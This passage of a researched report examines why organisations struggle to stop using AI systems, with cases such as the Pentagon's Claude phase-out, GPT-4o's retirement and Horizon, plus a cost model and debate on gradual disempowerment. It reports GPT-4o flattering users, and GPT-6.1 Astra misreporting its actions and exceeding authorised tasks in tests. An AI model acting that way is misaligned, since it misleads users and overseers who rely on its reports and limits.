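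On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. The law behind it covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that the restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude count as manipulation whatever the motive. The dissenting judge thought the word should cover only subversive or deceptive acts.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a review of each system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges said such a review would take time and money. It would also have shown, before the deadline, which units had no substitute. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the matter was still open in mid-November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

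Some people expected the order to be dropped. The chief information officer of one federal agency told Reuters of a plan to "slow-roll" the phase-out in the expectation of an agreement before the deadline. Contractors wondered whether to commit to OpenAI, Google or xAI, or to remove Claude in a way that would let them bring it back quickly. Waiting was reasonable, because anyone who switched promptly might have had to pay again to switch back.

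They had plenty of encouragement. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April the White House was discussing access to Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Trump met Amodei twice in the week before the Pentagon announced that it had stopped using Claude.

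The reports of deliberate delay date from the spring, however, and not everyone who delayed was hoping for a reversal. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were putting off the change because they were still using Claude to build new workflows. Hopes of a settlement therefore explain the slow start better than they explain the missed deadline. If Michael's figure is right, most of the work had moved by 10 September, and what remained may just have been the hardest part. Kahn thought the delay showed how painful it is to remove these systems once an organisation has integrated them.

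### A removal without a malfunction

The Pentagon eventually stopped using Claude, according to its own statement. The statement, as reported, did not mention the NSA. Seven months is well short of the 12 to 18 that Saunders thought a certification could take. If Michael was right about Maven, Palantir replaced Claude there even sooner. The Pentagon may have shortened its approvals, or the forecasts may have been too pessimistic.

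The Pentagon also had advantages that few deployers could expect. The order came from the president, several of the world's largest technology companies wanted the work, and the old model kept running until its replacements were ready. Deployers who lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June had no such period of overlap.

Claude still worked, and the quarrel was about the terms on which the Pentagon could use it. Hegseth praised its "exquisite capabilities" three days before he announced the ban. But Michael's memo of 2 March, which justified the designation, called the company an "unacceptable national security threat". If the memo is taken at face value, the Pentagon spent seven months of wartime relying on a system whose maker it considered hostile, which would be an extreme case of dependence.

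Lin did not believe the department really feared that Anthropic might alter the model. She pointed out that Hegseth had also threatened to compel Anthropic to supply Claude as essential to national security, and that Michael had continued to negotiate after writing his memo. The appeals court's majority thought the department had reasonable grounds for the fear. If Lin was right, the officials in charge saw little danger in leaving Claude running and could take their time. If Claude had begun to misidentify targets, they would have had to choose within days between a faulty model and analysts who could not keep up with a thousand targets a day.

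## When have other organisations stopped, or failed to stop?

The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude. OpenAI withdrew a faulty model update in about a day. The British Post Office was still using its Horizon accounting software more than five years after a court found serious faults in it. How quickly an organisation stops using a system seems to depend more on what can replace it than on how bad the fault is.

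| System | What was wrong | What could replace it | Time needed to stop | Who bore the cost of stopping or staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Flattered users and encouraged rash decisions | The previous version | About a day | Mostly OpenAI |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, from August 2025 | No sudden fault; OpenAI had a newer model | GPT-5, which some users thought worse | Six months | Users who relied on it |
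| Codex models, 2023 | No fault reported | Newer models for programming, nothing for repeating old experiments | Nine months; OpenAI had planned three days | Researchers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Misreported its actions and exceeded its instructions | Its predecessor, already in use | None, as it was unreleased | OpenAI |
| Horizon, from 2019 | Had produced false shortfalls in branch accounts | Nothing ready | Unfinished in 2025 | Sub-postmasters and taxpayers |

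### A previous version to go back to

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched the reactions over the weekend and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. That night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

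The previous version was an almost perfect substitute, because it had served the same users a few days earlier and nobody had had time to arrange their work around the new one. Users therefore lost very little when the new version was withdrawn. Any harm to them came from following the model's bad advice while the fault lasted.

OpenAI did not catch the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear, before release. Automated tests gave good results and users in a small trial liked the model, but no test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let behavioural problems block future releases, even when the measurements looked good.

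The insurer could go back to an earlier version of its language model in much the same way, if the provider still offered one. The insurer might take longer than a weekend to notice the fault, because it has far fewer users to complain.

### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI had difficulty retiring GPT-4o. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5, made the new model the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Subscribers protested, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* says the company reversed its decision within 24 hours.

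In its later retirement notice, OpenAI (2026) gave two reasons for bringing GPT-4o back. Some subscribers had needed more time to move their work, such as brainstorming for creative projects, and they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. The first is an ordinary switching cost, but a person who misses GPT-4o as a companion may find no other model an adequate substitute, however capable it is.

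Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, tried to separate practical dependence on GPT-4o from attachment to it. Two researchers labelled 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #Keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 13 per cent, or 192 posts, expressed dependence on the model for work or other practical tasks. One creative professional wrote that losing it without notice was a huge blow to business. Attachment appeared in 27 per cent of all posts, including 93 of the 192 that expressed practical dependence. Only 99 posts, or 7 per cent of the total, expressed practical dependence without attachment.

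Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, followed the campaign until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 per cent mentioned trust or a relationship with the model and 28 per cent said there was no equivalent alternative. Another 11 per cent mentioned personalised help or a shared history of working together, and most of these also mentioned trust or the relationship. The 28 per cent figure is hard to interpret because it covers both practical functions and the personal value people found in the model. It could include a novelist whose editing prompts had stopped working and someone who felt that only GPT-4o understood them.

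Both studies sampled people who had joined a campaign, and Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, so the studies cannot show how many of ChatGPT's users depended on GPT-4o. OpenAI said that by January 2026 only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model on a given day. The share would have been higher among paying subscribers, because OpenAI had restored the model only to them. ChatGPT has so many users that 0.1 per cent could still mean several hundred thousand people.

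OpenAI retired GPT-4o in stages. In September 2025 it confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen. People attached to GPT-4o could therefore lose it in the conversations that mattered most to them. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep it until 3 April inside custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular purpose).

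Developers got the most time before losing GPT-4o. They use OpenAI's models through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests to a model, and OpenAI is due to remove GPT-4o from it on 14 January 2027, 17 months after first removing the model from ChatGPT. But the API was only a partial substitute for ChatGPT's users, because the version that matched the one in ChatGPT was withdrawn from the API on 17 February 2026, and the most recent remaining version dates from November 2024.

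OpenAI announced the API shutdown on 14 October 2026, three months in advance. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timetable. OpenAI gave no reason for the shorter notice, though it may have put these models in another category.

### When only the same model will do

On Monday 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would close its Codex models that Thursday, giving users three days' notice. These models wrote program code and were unrelated to the coding agent OpenAI later gave the same name. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* reported that 96 computer science papers mentioned Codex in their abstracts, and that the true number was probably higher.

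OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, as a replacement for Codex. This was reasonable advice for ordinary programming. *Evaluating Diverse Large Language Models for Automatic and General Bug Reproduction* (2023) describes using language models to write tests that reproduce reported software bugs. The March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo reproduced 164 bugs, about as many as Codex had. The June version reproduced only 72, because it wrote whole files of tests where the researchers' software expected single tests. After the researchers rewrote the prompt, the June version did about as well as the March version.

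Researchers who wanted to check an earlier experiment could not do so with a different model, even a better one. If the new model gives a different result, they can't tell whether the original paper was wrong or the change of model caused the difference.

OpenAI changed its plans after the protests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had not realised how much people liked Codex and would keep supporting it for researchers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* (2023). A spokesman pointed out that Codex had always been a free, limited trial, so users had some warning not to build on it. AI Snake Oil criticised the offer because researchers had to apply, OpenAI decided who qualified, and access would last only for an unspecified "limited period".

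One team was studying how beginners use Codex when OpenAI announced in March 2023 that it would shut the model down. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) reports that a shutdown that week would have seriously compromised the results, and it advises other researchers to use open models even if these perform less well. OpenAI then delayed the shutdown, which gave the team time. *Deprecations*, OpenAI's official list of retirements, gives a second shutdown date of 4 January 2024 for the main Codex model, more than nine months after the first. The list now recommends GPT-4o as the replacement, a model that did not exist in March 2023 and is also about to be shut down.

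Keeping old models available would make it possible to repeat only some of the research that used them. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, tried to repeat 18 studies that had used OpenAI's models. Thirteen could not be repeated because their code or data were incomplete or could not be run. Of the other five, two gave results that partly matched the originals, and none matched fully.

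Retirements still cause problems for researchers. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) found that ten of the 15 models it named were no longer available by mid-July 2026. It withdrew one finding because the original evidence could not settle it and the test could no longer be repeated on the same models. Wu's study of #Keep4o will soon have a similar problem, because Wu sorted the posts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will also shut down on 14 January 2027.

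### Stopping before release

A provider can avoid most of these difficulties by finding the fault before anybody uses the model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking first, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). The model was also more deceptive than its predecessor. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reported that it had improved in other ways, and gave up less often when a task became hard.

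Customers did not have to migrate because they already had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026). Some may have planned around the new model's expected abilities, but they still had a working service.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra at an awkward time. It was about to hold its annual developer conference, and its rival Anthropic launched a new model the same day. OpenAI could recover part of its investment because it planned to keep the underlying model and train it further, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

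The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o update, but the company had other reasons to be careful. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face that summer, a Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI, and Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from releasing models without outside safety checks. The case shows that a provider can give up a nearly finished model at short notice. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do if it found the same faults in a model that millions of people were already using for their work.

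### Horizon

Horizon is the best documented case of an organisation that could not stop using a system, though it is accounting software with no AI in it. The Post Office, which the British government owns, began installing it in 1999 from the Japanese supplier Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. When the cash fell short, the Post Office usually demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

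In December 2019, the High Court ruled that faults in the Post Office's Horizon software could create false shortfalls and had done so. The judge found that the original version, in use until 2010, had not been "remotely robust", but considered the version in use at the time of the trial much more reliable. That gave the Post Office some grounds for keeping the software while it looked for a replacement.

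The Post Office could not have switched off its Horizon computer system without closing its counters or withdrawing many of their services. More than 11,000 branches used Horizon to sell stamps, accept parcels and handle cash for the customers of most British banks. Sub-postmasters had once done their accounts on paper, but they could not authorise bank withdrawals that way.

The Post Office had tried to replace Horizon before the ruling, in a project with IBM that it abandoned in the mid-2010s. In 2021 it started building its own replacement under the New Branch IT programme, and hoped to leave Horizon by 2025. The forecast cost rose from about £180 million to about £1.1 billion, and the dates slipped. The Post Office then decided to buy existing software instead of building its own. In the meantime it repeatedly extended its contract with Fujitsu.

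In the summer of 2025, the Post Office invited bids for two contracts, one for software to replace Horizon and the other for a company to take over running Horizon from Fujitsu until the replacement was ready. It was preparing to replace Fujitsu several years before it could stop using Horizon.

Sub-postmasters suffered most of the harm. They lost savings, businesses and homes, and some went to prison. Taxpayers have since paid more than £1 billion in compensation. Problems continued after the ruling. In a 2024 YouGov survey for the public inquiry, more than half of the sub-postmasters who answered reported unexplained discrepancies within the previous year. The survey could not show how many of these came from Horizon and how many from mistakes at the counter, an uncertainty that sub-postmasters have also had to live with.

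Like the insurer, the Post Office had let its old method lapse. But the Post Office had to replace a whole application, with links to banks and thousands of counters. The insurer might only need a new model, and could switch in weeks if another one passed its tests.

### Studies of cancelled algorithms

*Automating Public Services* (2022), by Redden, Brand and colleagues at Cardiff University's Data Justice Lab, identified 61 automated systems that public bodies in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States had paused or cancelled. The systems served purposes such as detecting benefit fraud, protecting children and policing. Many were cancelled for more than one reason. Agencies often doubted that a system worked well enough, and lawsuits, press investigations and civil society campaigns also played a part.

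Johnson, Moharana and colleagues studied 40 cases of algorithm abandonment in *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a paper for FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They defined abandonment as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using an algorithm because of actual or potential harm. Using thematic analysis, which groups the ideas that recur across accounts of the cases, they found that campaigns against an algorithm typically went through six phases, which can repeat. People find a harm (discovery), work out its cause (diagnosis), publicise it (dissemination) and argue with the organisation (dialogue), which then decides what to do (decision) and ends the system (death).

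Dependence plays little part in the main results of either study. None of the six phases is a search for a replacement, and the common reasons for cancellation in the Data Justice Lab's review concern the system's performance, its legality and public opposition to it. Neither study's results include a count of cancellations that dependence delayed. The definition in *The Fall of an Algorithm* also excludes any system that an organisation dropped only because it had found something cheaper or better.

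How quickly an organisation gives in to a campaign can still depend on whether it has a replacement available. In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its school-leaving examinations, and the regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to set the grades. When the results came out on 13 August, nearly 40 per cent of A-level grades were lower than teachers had recommended. Pupils protested, and four days later the government let them have their teachers' grades if these were higher. It could do so because schools had already submitted a grade for every pupil for the algorithm to use. Much of the burden fell on universities, which suddenly had to find room for more students. If schools had not submitted grades, a reversal would have taken weeks, and university courses were about to start.

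### Systems that nobody cancelled

Both studies began with systems that organisations had given up, so they were bound to miss most of the cases in which dependence prevented a cancellation. Nobody knows the real numbers, but an invented example shows that the effect could be large. Suppose 100 organisations each find a serious fault in a system, and half of them could easily replace it. Of the 50 that could, 40 cancel it, but only 5 of the other 50 do. A researcher who studied the 45 cancelled systems would find that just 5, or 11 per cent, had been hard to replace, and might conclude that dependence rarely matters. But among the 55 systems still running, 45, or 82 per cent, would be hard to replace.

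When an organisation cancels a system, it usually announces the decision or a newspaper reports it. It has no reason to announce that it looked into a fault and kept the system running. A decision to continue may appear only in the minutes of a meeting, and often nobody makes one because nobody raises the question of stopping.

The cases in this section are an unusual selection too. OpenAI published its own account of the GPT-4o update, and it withdrew Codex and GPT-4o from users who complained in public. Horizon is documented in detail because 555 claimants took the Post Office to court and a public inquiry could then demand the Post Office's internal papers. When an organisation keeps a mediocre system for years without causing serious harm, outsiders will seldom have anything to study.

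## How does dependence change a shutdown decision?

An organisation that finds a serious fault in its AI system can stop using the system at once, phase it out or keep it. Dependence makes the first two options more expensive, sometimes more expensive than keeping a harmful system. A short calculation with invented figures can illustrate when that happens.

### Three options and what they cost

Suppose the insurer discovers that its language model wrongly turns down some claims for water damage. Let *h* be the harm this does each month to the insurer and its customers combined. Finding, testing and approving a replacement would take *T* months, and the switching cost would be *S*. If the insurer switched the model off before the replacement was ready, it would have to use its fallback and lose *l* each month through overtime, late replies and customers who leave. The replacement's own faults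 would do harm *g* each month, and the insurer expects to use it for *P* months. The insurer measures *h*, *l* and *g* against a system that makes no mistakes.

Over the whole period of T + P months, the three options cost:

- stopping now: Tl + S + Pg
- phase-out: Th + S + Pg
- keeping the system: (T + P)h

Stopping now and phasing out differ only in the first T months, when the insurer uses its fallback if it stops and the faulty model if it phases out. Stopping now is therefore cheaper than a phase-out only if h is greater than l. Phasing out costs the same as keeping the model during those months, because the faulty model runs either way. After that, the insurer pays Ph if it keeps the model and S + Pg if it replaces it. A phase-out is cheaper than keeping the model only if h is greater than g + S/P, the replacement's monthly shortfall plus the switching cost spread over the months of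 use.

Let h be 4, l 10, T 6, S 60, g 1 and P 30, with money in tens of thousands of dollars. The first row of the table gives the result for these values, and each other row changes one assumption.

| Case | Stop now | Phase out | Keep | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 150 | 114 | 144 | Phase out |
| Good fallback (l = 3) | 108 | 114 | 144 | Stop now |
| Expensive switch (S = 120) | 210 | 174 | 144 | Keep |
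| Insurer bears half the harm | 150 | 102 | 72 | Keep |

With a good fallback, the insurer should stop using the model at once. It could even give up AI permanently, since 36 months on the fallback would also cost 108. Doubling the switching cost creates what economists call lock-in, where keeping the model becomes the cheapest option even though neither its harm nor the quality of the replacement has changed.

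Lock-in raises S. Lost knowledge raises l, and it can also lengthen T if nobody remembers enough to test a replacement. A shortage of good substitutes raises g, T or both.

The result also depends on how far ahead the insurer looks. The replacement saves 3 a month, so it takes 20 months to repay a switching cost of 60. A manager who expects a much better model within a year might reasonably keep the faulty one until then. A manager who expects to change jobs within a year might also keep it, but with much less justification.

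*The Challenger* (2025), a mathematical study of when to replace a machine-learning model, also includes a one-time switching cost for integration, deployment and disruption. It adds the cost of evaluating the new model and lets the performance gap between the old and new models change over time. The costs determine whether switching is worthwhile at all, and the changing gap determines the best time to switch. In the insurer's case the gap is constant, so if replacing the model is worthwhile, waiting has no benefit and costs 3 a month.

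### What the calculation leaves out

So far the harm has been a steady, known 4 a month. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) calculates expected harm by multiplying the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how widely the damage spreads. Suppose the insurer's model also has some chance each month of making an error that costs 1,000, or $10 million. If the chance is 1 per cent, the expected harm rises from 4 to 14 a month and the insurer should stop at once. If it is 0.5 per cent, the expected harm is 9 and a phase-out is still slightly cheaper. The insurer could hardly use its records to distinguish these cases, because even at 1 per cent such an error would happen only about once in eight years.

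An average also treats damage that money can repair the same as damage it cannot. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* concludes that reviewing an AI agent's actions and undoing their effects cannot replace prevention when the harm is irreversible. The insurer can reopen a claim it wrongly refused, so it may be able to run the old model safely for six months if it checks the refusals. A hospital cannot reverse a death caused by its software missing an infection, so it has a stronger case for stopping the software at once, unless its fallback would also miss infections.

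The calculation assumes that the insurer learns nothing while it waits. According to *Metis AI* (2026), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck showed in 1994 that making an irreversible commitment is equivalent to exercising a financial option when the outcome is uncertain and the timing is flexible. Committing gives up the valuable chance to decide later with better information.

Suppose the insurer thinks the monthly harm is equally likely to be 2 or 6. The average is still 4, so starting the phase-out today has an expected cost of 114. A one-month audit could establish the true figure. If the harm is 2, the insurer keeps the model and the total cost is 72. If it is 6, the insurer starts the phase-out a month late and the total cost is 131. The average of these is 101.5, so the audit is worth doing if it costs less than 12.5, but a delay without an audit would gain nothing.

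Managers may also want to wait for a better replacement. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models how companies adopt AI and includes a measure of how much an installed system benefits from later advances. A modular system benefits more, while one that needs new engineering or a new vendor for each upgrade benefits little. An insurer whose replacement will be easy to upgrade therefore has less reason to wait for next year's model.

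Waiting can also increase dependence. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models a population of agents who do a task either with their own skill or with AI, and whose skill may erode when they use AI. A temporary advantage for AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave the population relying on it after the advantage ends. Two populations with the same number of AI users and the same average skill can also end up in opposite states, depending on how expertise is divided between users and non-users. These results come from mathematics and simulations, and do not show how fast dependence grows in a real company.

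A small change to the insurer's figures has a similar effect. Suppose the switching cost rises by 3 for every month of delay, because people who understand the work keep leaving. An insurer that always compares costs over the next 36 months would find a phase-out cheaper at first. After ten months the switching cost reaches 90 and the two options cost the same. After that, keeping the model is cheaper, even though the model has not improved. A manager could repeat the calculation correctly every quarter and still postpone the phase-out until it is no longer the cheaper option.

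*AI Debris* (2026) argues that biased decisions, dependent workflows and doubts about an organisation's legitimacy can all remain after it withdraws a system. After shutting down its model, the insurer would still have to find the customers whose claims it had wrongly refused, and there will be more of them the longer the model runs.

Finally, the insurer could withdraw the model from only part of its work. If all the harm comes from water damage claims, and these make up a fifth of the letters, it could give just those letters back to people, which would take about seven clerks. If the loss on the fallback falls in proportion, it would be 2 a month, or 72 over the whole period, which is less than for any of the three options in the original case. This works only if the insurer knows which claims the harm comes from.

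### When somebody else bears the harm

In the last row of the table, the insurer counts only half of the harm because its customers bear the rest. Keeping the model then costs the insurer 72, and a phase-out costs it 102. For the insurer and its customers together, keeping the model still costs 144, which is 30 more than a phase-out. Economists call harm that falls on others an externality, and it could explain why an organisation keeps a harmful system without making any mistake in its own accounts. The Post Office faced a less extreme version of this choice with Horizon, whose faults mainly hurt the people who ran its branches.

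The insurer would have to bear more than three-quarters of the harm, whether through compensation, fines or lost customers, before a phase-out became its cheapest option. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that compares AI with earlier technologies such as electricity, argues that companies neglect safety when they can leave others to bear the cost of the harm, and stop doing so once regulation makes them pay. Its historical examples include steamboats, mines and meatpacking.

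The essay's main recent example is self-driving cars. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did better than Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. The essay argues that safety helped cause these results. Losing its licence clearly hurt Cruise, but four companies, counting Tesla, are too few to establish the broader claim. The essay contrasts the self-driving companies with social media companies, whose harms are much harder to trace to a product. The insurer is probably closer to the social media companies, because a customer whose claim is politely refused may never learn that a language model got it wrong, whereas the public soon knows who made a car that hits somebody.

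Organisations can also harm others less visibly when they stop training people whom their competitors might later need to hire. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) gives the private benefit of AI use as B(a) + β<sub>P</sub>H and the social benefit as B(a) + β<sub>S</sub>H. Here *a* is the amount of AI use, B is its current net benefit and H is the future value of people's ability to handle unfamiliar problems. The paper assumes that private decision-makers give this ability less weight than society does, so β<sub>P</sub> is smaller than β<sub>S</sub>. If AI use erodes the ability, they will adopt more AI than is best for society, although the paper allows that moderate use can benefit both them and society.

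### Sound and unsound reasons to continue

An organisation has a good reason to keep using a faulty system if the fallback would do more harm, the replacement has the same fault, or too little time remains to recover the cost of switching. It also has a good reason to wait if an audit will soon finish. These reasons all concern the future, and any of them can stop applying.

The three formulas leave out money already spent because the insurer has spent it whichever option it chooses. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes the sunk-cost fallacy as the tendency to continue a project because of past spending, when only future costs and benefits should matter. The psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer demonstrated it in 1985 by asking people whether a company should spend a final million dollars on an aircraft that a competitor had already surpassed. About 85 per cent agreed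 when the company had already put most of the budget into the project, but only 17 per cent when it had spent nothing.

Asking an AI system for advice may not remove this bias entirely. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* tested an AI decision model called Jev on the same task. All 2,000 responses were against investing, but earlier spending raised the average probability that Jev assigned to investing from 1 per cent to 6 or 7 per cent, depending on the order of the answers.

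Past spending can still matter if it produced something useful. If the insurer has a good set of test letters, they will save it money on any future migration, and that saving belongs in the calculation. Counting what the insurer spent on the letters instead would be the sunk-cost fallacy.

A related error is escalation of commitment, in which people persist with a failing course of action and may put more resources into it. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (2025) reviews explanations proposed since the 1970s, including sunk costs, the belief that a project is almost finished, and feeling personally responsible for the original choice. The insurer's finance director chose the language model and would have to admit a mistake to remove it, while a successor could blame the predecessor. Nearing completion can justify continuing if the remaining work is cheap and the result will be useful, but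 projects can seem almost finished for years, as the Post Office's replacement for Horizon did.

People may also claim that nothing else can do the work, as a unit seeking an exemption from the Pentagon's ban had to. This claim is weak if nobody has looked for a substitute. The insurer could test it by running 200 old letters through a rival model and having a few people answer another 200 by hand, which would give it rough figures for g and l within a couple of weeks.

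Those who make the claim often have an interest in it. If the system were shut down, its provider would lose a customer and employees would have to rebuild their routines. On a much larger scale, Jedlička (2026) suggests in *Why do we need social singularity?* that AI companies, their employees and the firms that depend on them could form a powerful bloc that defends the technology and encourages further dependence. People with an interest in the claim may still be right. Employees who use a system every day may know about rare but important letters that a sample of 200 would miss. The insurer should ask them for examples and add those to the test.

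### Authority without control

If keeping a faulty system is always the cheapest option, an organisation is unlikely to switch it off, even though it still has the right to. Some AI safety researchers fear that the same could happen to whole societies, even if no AI system resists being shut down.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that an organisation may have the legal authority and physical access to shut down an AI system but no workable alternative to it, which weakens its control in practice. They therefore ask whether people can take back the work they have delegated, whatever their formal rights. The common reply that people can always turn a dangerous machine off assumes that they will notice the danger in time, trace it to parts they can reach, and stop those parts without creating a greater hazard. Fallback systems, human expertise and tested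 procedures can all make a shutdown easier. Sienicki and Sienicki do not think a loss of control is inevitable, and they do not estimate how likely it is.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how many such decisions could add up. It argues that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they need people to work, pay taxes and carry out orders. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, a company that insists on close human oversight will lose business to one that does not. Companies and workers will also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, even before it can do so. Fewer people will then be able to do the work, which makes the eventual handover more necessary.

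Government could change in a similar way. Politicians might still pass the laws but ask AI systems what to pass, how to write it and what the existing law means. Oversight boards might need other AI systems to help them understand the ones they oversee. Elections would continue, but voters would have less influence on what the government did.

Kulveit and colleagues do not expect one institution to rescue the others. For example, if a government supported people who had lost their wages, they would depend more on the government, while it would depend less on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become effectively irreversible and might even end in human extinction. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) similarly argues that institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will rationally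 remove it, leaving people with votes and formal authority but little power.

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) argues that people could lose their autonomy even if AI always acted in their best interests. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for somebody who cannot make them well. People who always received better decisions from AI would have no reason to practise making their own. Krook assumes that nothing can compensate for a loss of autonomy. Someone who gladly leaves a tax return to an accountant might accept more delegation than Krook would, though perhaps not in every part of life.

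Competition could also discourage AI developers from withdrawing a dangerous model. Sienicki and Sienicki note that an organisation may recognise a risk and deploy a system anyway because it expects its competitors to go ahead. Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety group Redwood Research, argued in 2024 that developers might keep deploying a model even after catching it misbehaving, for much the same reason. A developer that withdraws its model loses customers at once, and it may also conclude that withdrawal would prevent very little harm because a rival's model would do the same damage. Every developer could reason this way and keep its model in service.

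OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that developers do not always reason this way. But the model was unreleased, so OpenAI lost no existing customers by shelving it.

### Reasons to expect that people will keep control

*AI as Normal Technology* disputes the economic premise of this argument. It predicts that poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be worth using in business, so companies will have a commercial reason to keep control. It also predicts that more and more human work will consist of specifying what AI should do and monitoring the result, much as factory workers now supervise machines. Where mistakes are serious, the essay predicts that organisations will adopt AI slowly, partly because of regulation. It leaves military AI out of its analysis, so a case like the Pentagon's is not direct evidence against it.

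In one of the essay's own examples, the health software company Epic sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. The example shows that a product can reach hospitals before anyone discovers how poorly it performs. Market pressure may remove it later, but by then customers may depend on it.

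The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can manage the risk by controlling AI systems without also giving them the goals their makers intend (alignment). The speed of adoption affects a shutdown decision because organisations need time to learn how a system fails while they can still do without it. The insurer in this example went from twelve clerks to none in three years.

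Competition among AI models also reduces T, S and g, because a deployer with several good models to choose from can replace a faulty one sooner and at lower cost. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a single provider would find it hard to become indispensable for ordinary work. But competition among deployers can raise l, because an insurer that falls back on human clerks will lose customers faster if every other insurer answers letters the same day. Competition therefore makes it easier to switch models but harder to give up AI altogether. Kulveit and colleagues worry mainly about the second effect.

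*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that a gradual danger gives people time to understand and respond to it, perhaps with AI's help. It also warns that refusing to hand decisions to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because human leaders can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. It argues that gradual disempowerment is not really a separate risk, because the most convincing versions of the argument for it depend on either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over everyone else.

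The point about time is reasonable but incomplete, because Collingridge's dilemma applies to gradual changes too. Whether people respond in time depends on whether they learn about the harm faster than the cost of correcting it rises. The insurer whose switching cost rose by 3 a month had ten months, which would be enough only if it was watching for the harm.

Jedlička raises a different objection, that accounts like that of Kulveit and colleagues include only the feedback that makes matters worse and treat people as if they would accept their decline without resisting. He expects strikes, political movements and conflict between those who gain from AI and those who lose. US film and television writers, for instance, went on strike in 2023 partly to demand rules on the use of AI. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths because their institutions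 differ, which makes a uniform global loss of control less likely.

Jedlička's history gives only limited reassurance. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, but he concedes that such revolts often had little lasting direct effect. He also lists sunk costs and organisational routines among the reasons why societies get locked into a technology. Resistance makes the outcome less predictable, but it does not guarantee that people remain able to reverse it.

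The argument is more convincing for a single organisation than for humanity. Horizon shows that an organisation can keep authority over a system for years yet be unable to stop using it. For this to become a permanent loss of human control, a great many organisations would have to lose their alternatives, and governments, competitors and the public would all have to fail to restore them. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons why each might fail, but no evidence yet shows that all of them would.

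### The harm of stopping too quickly

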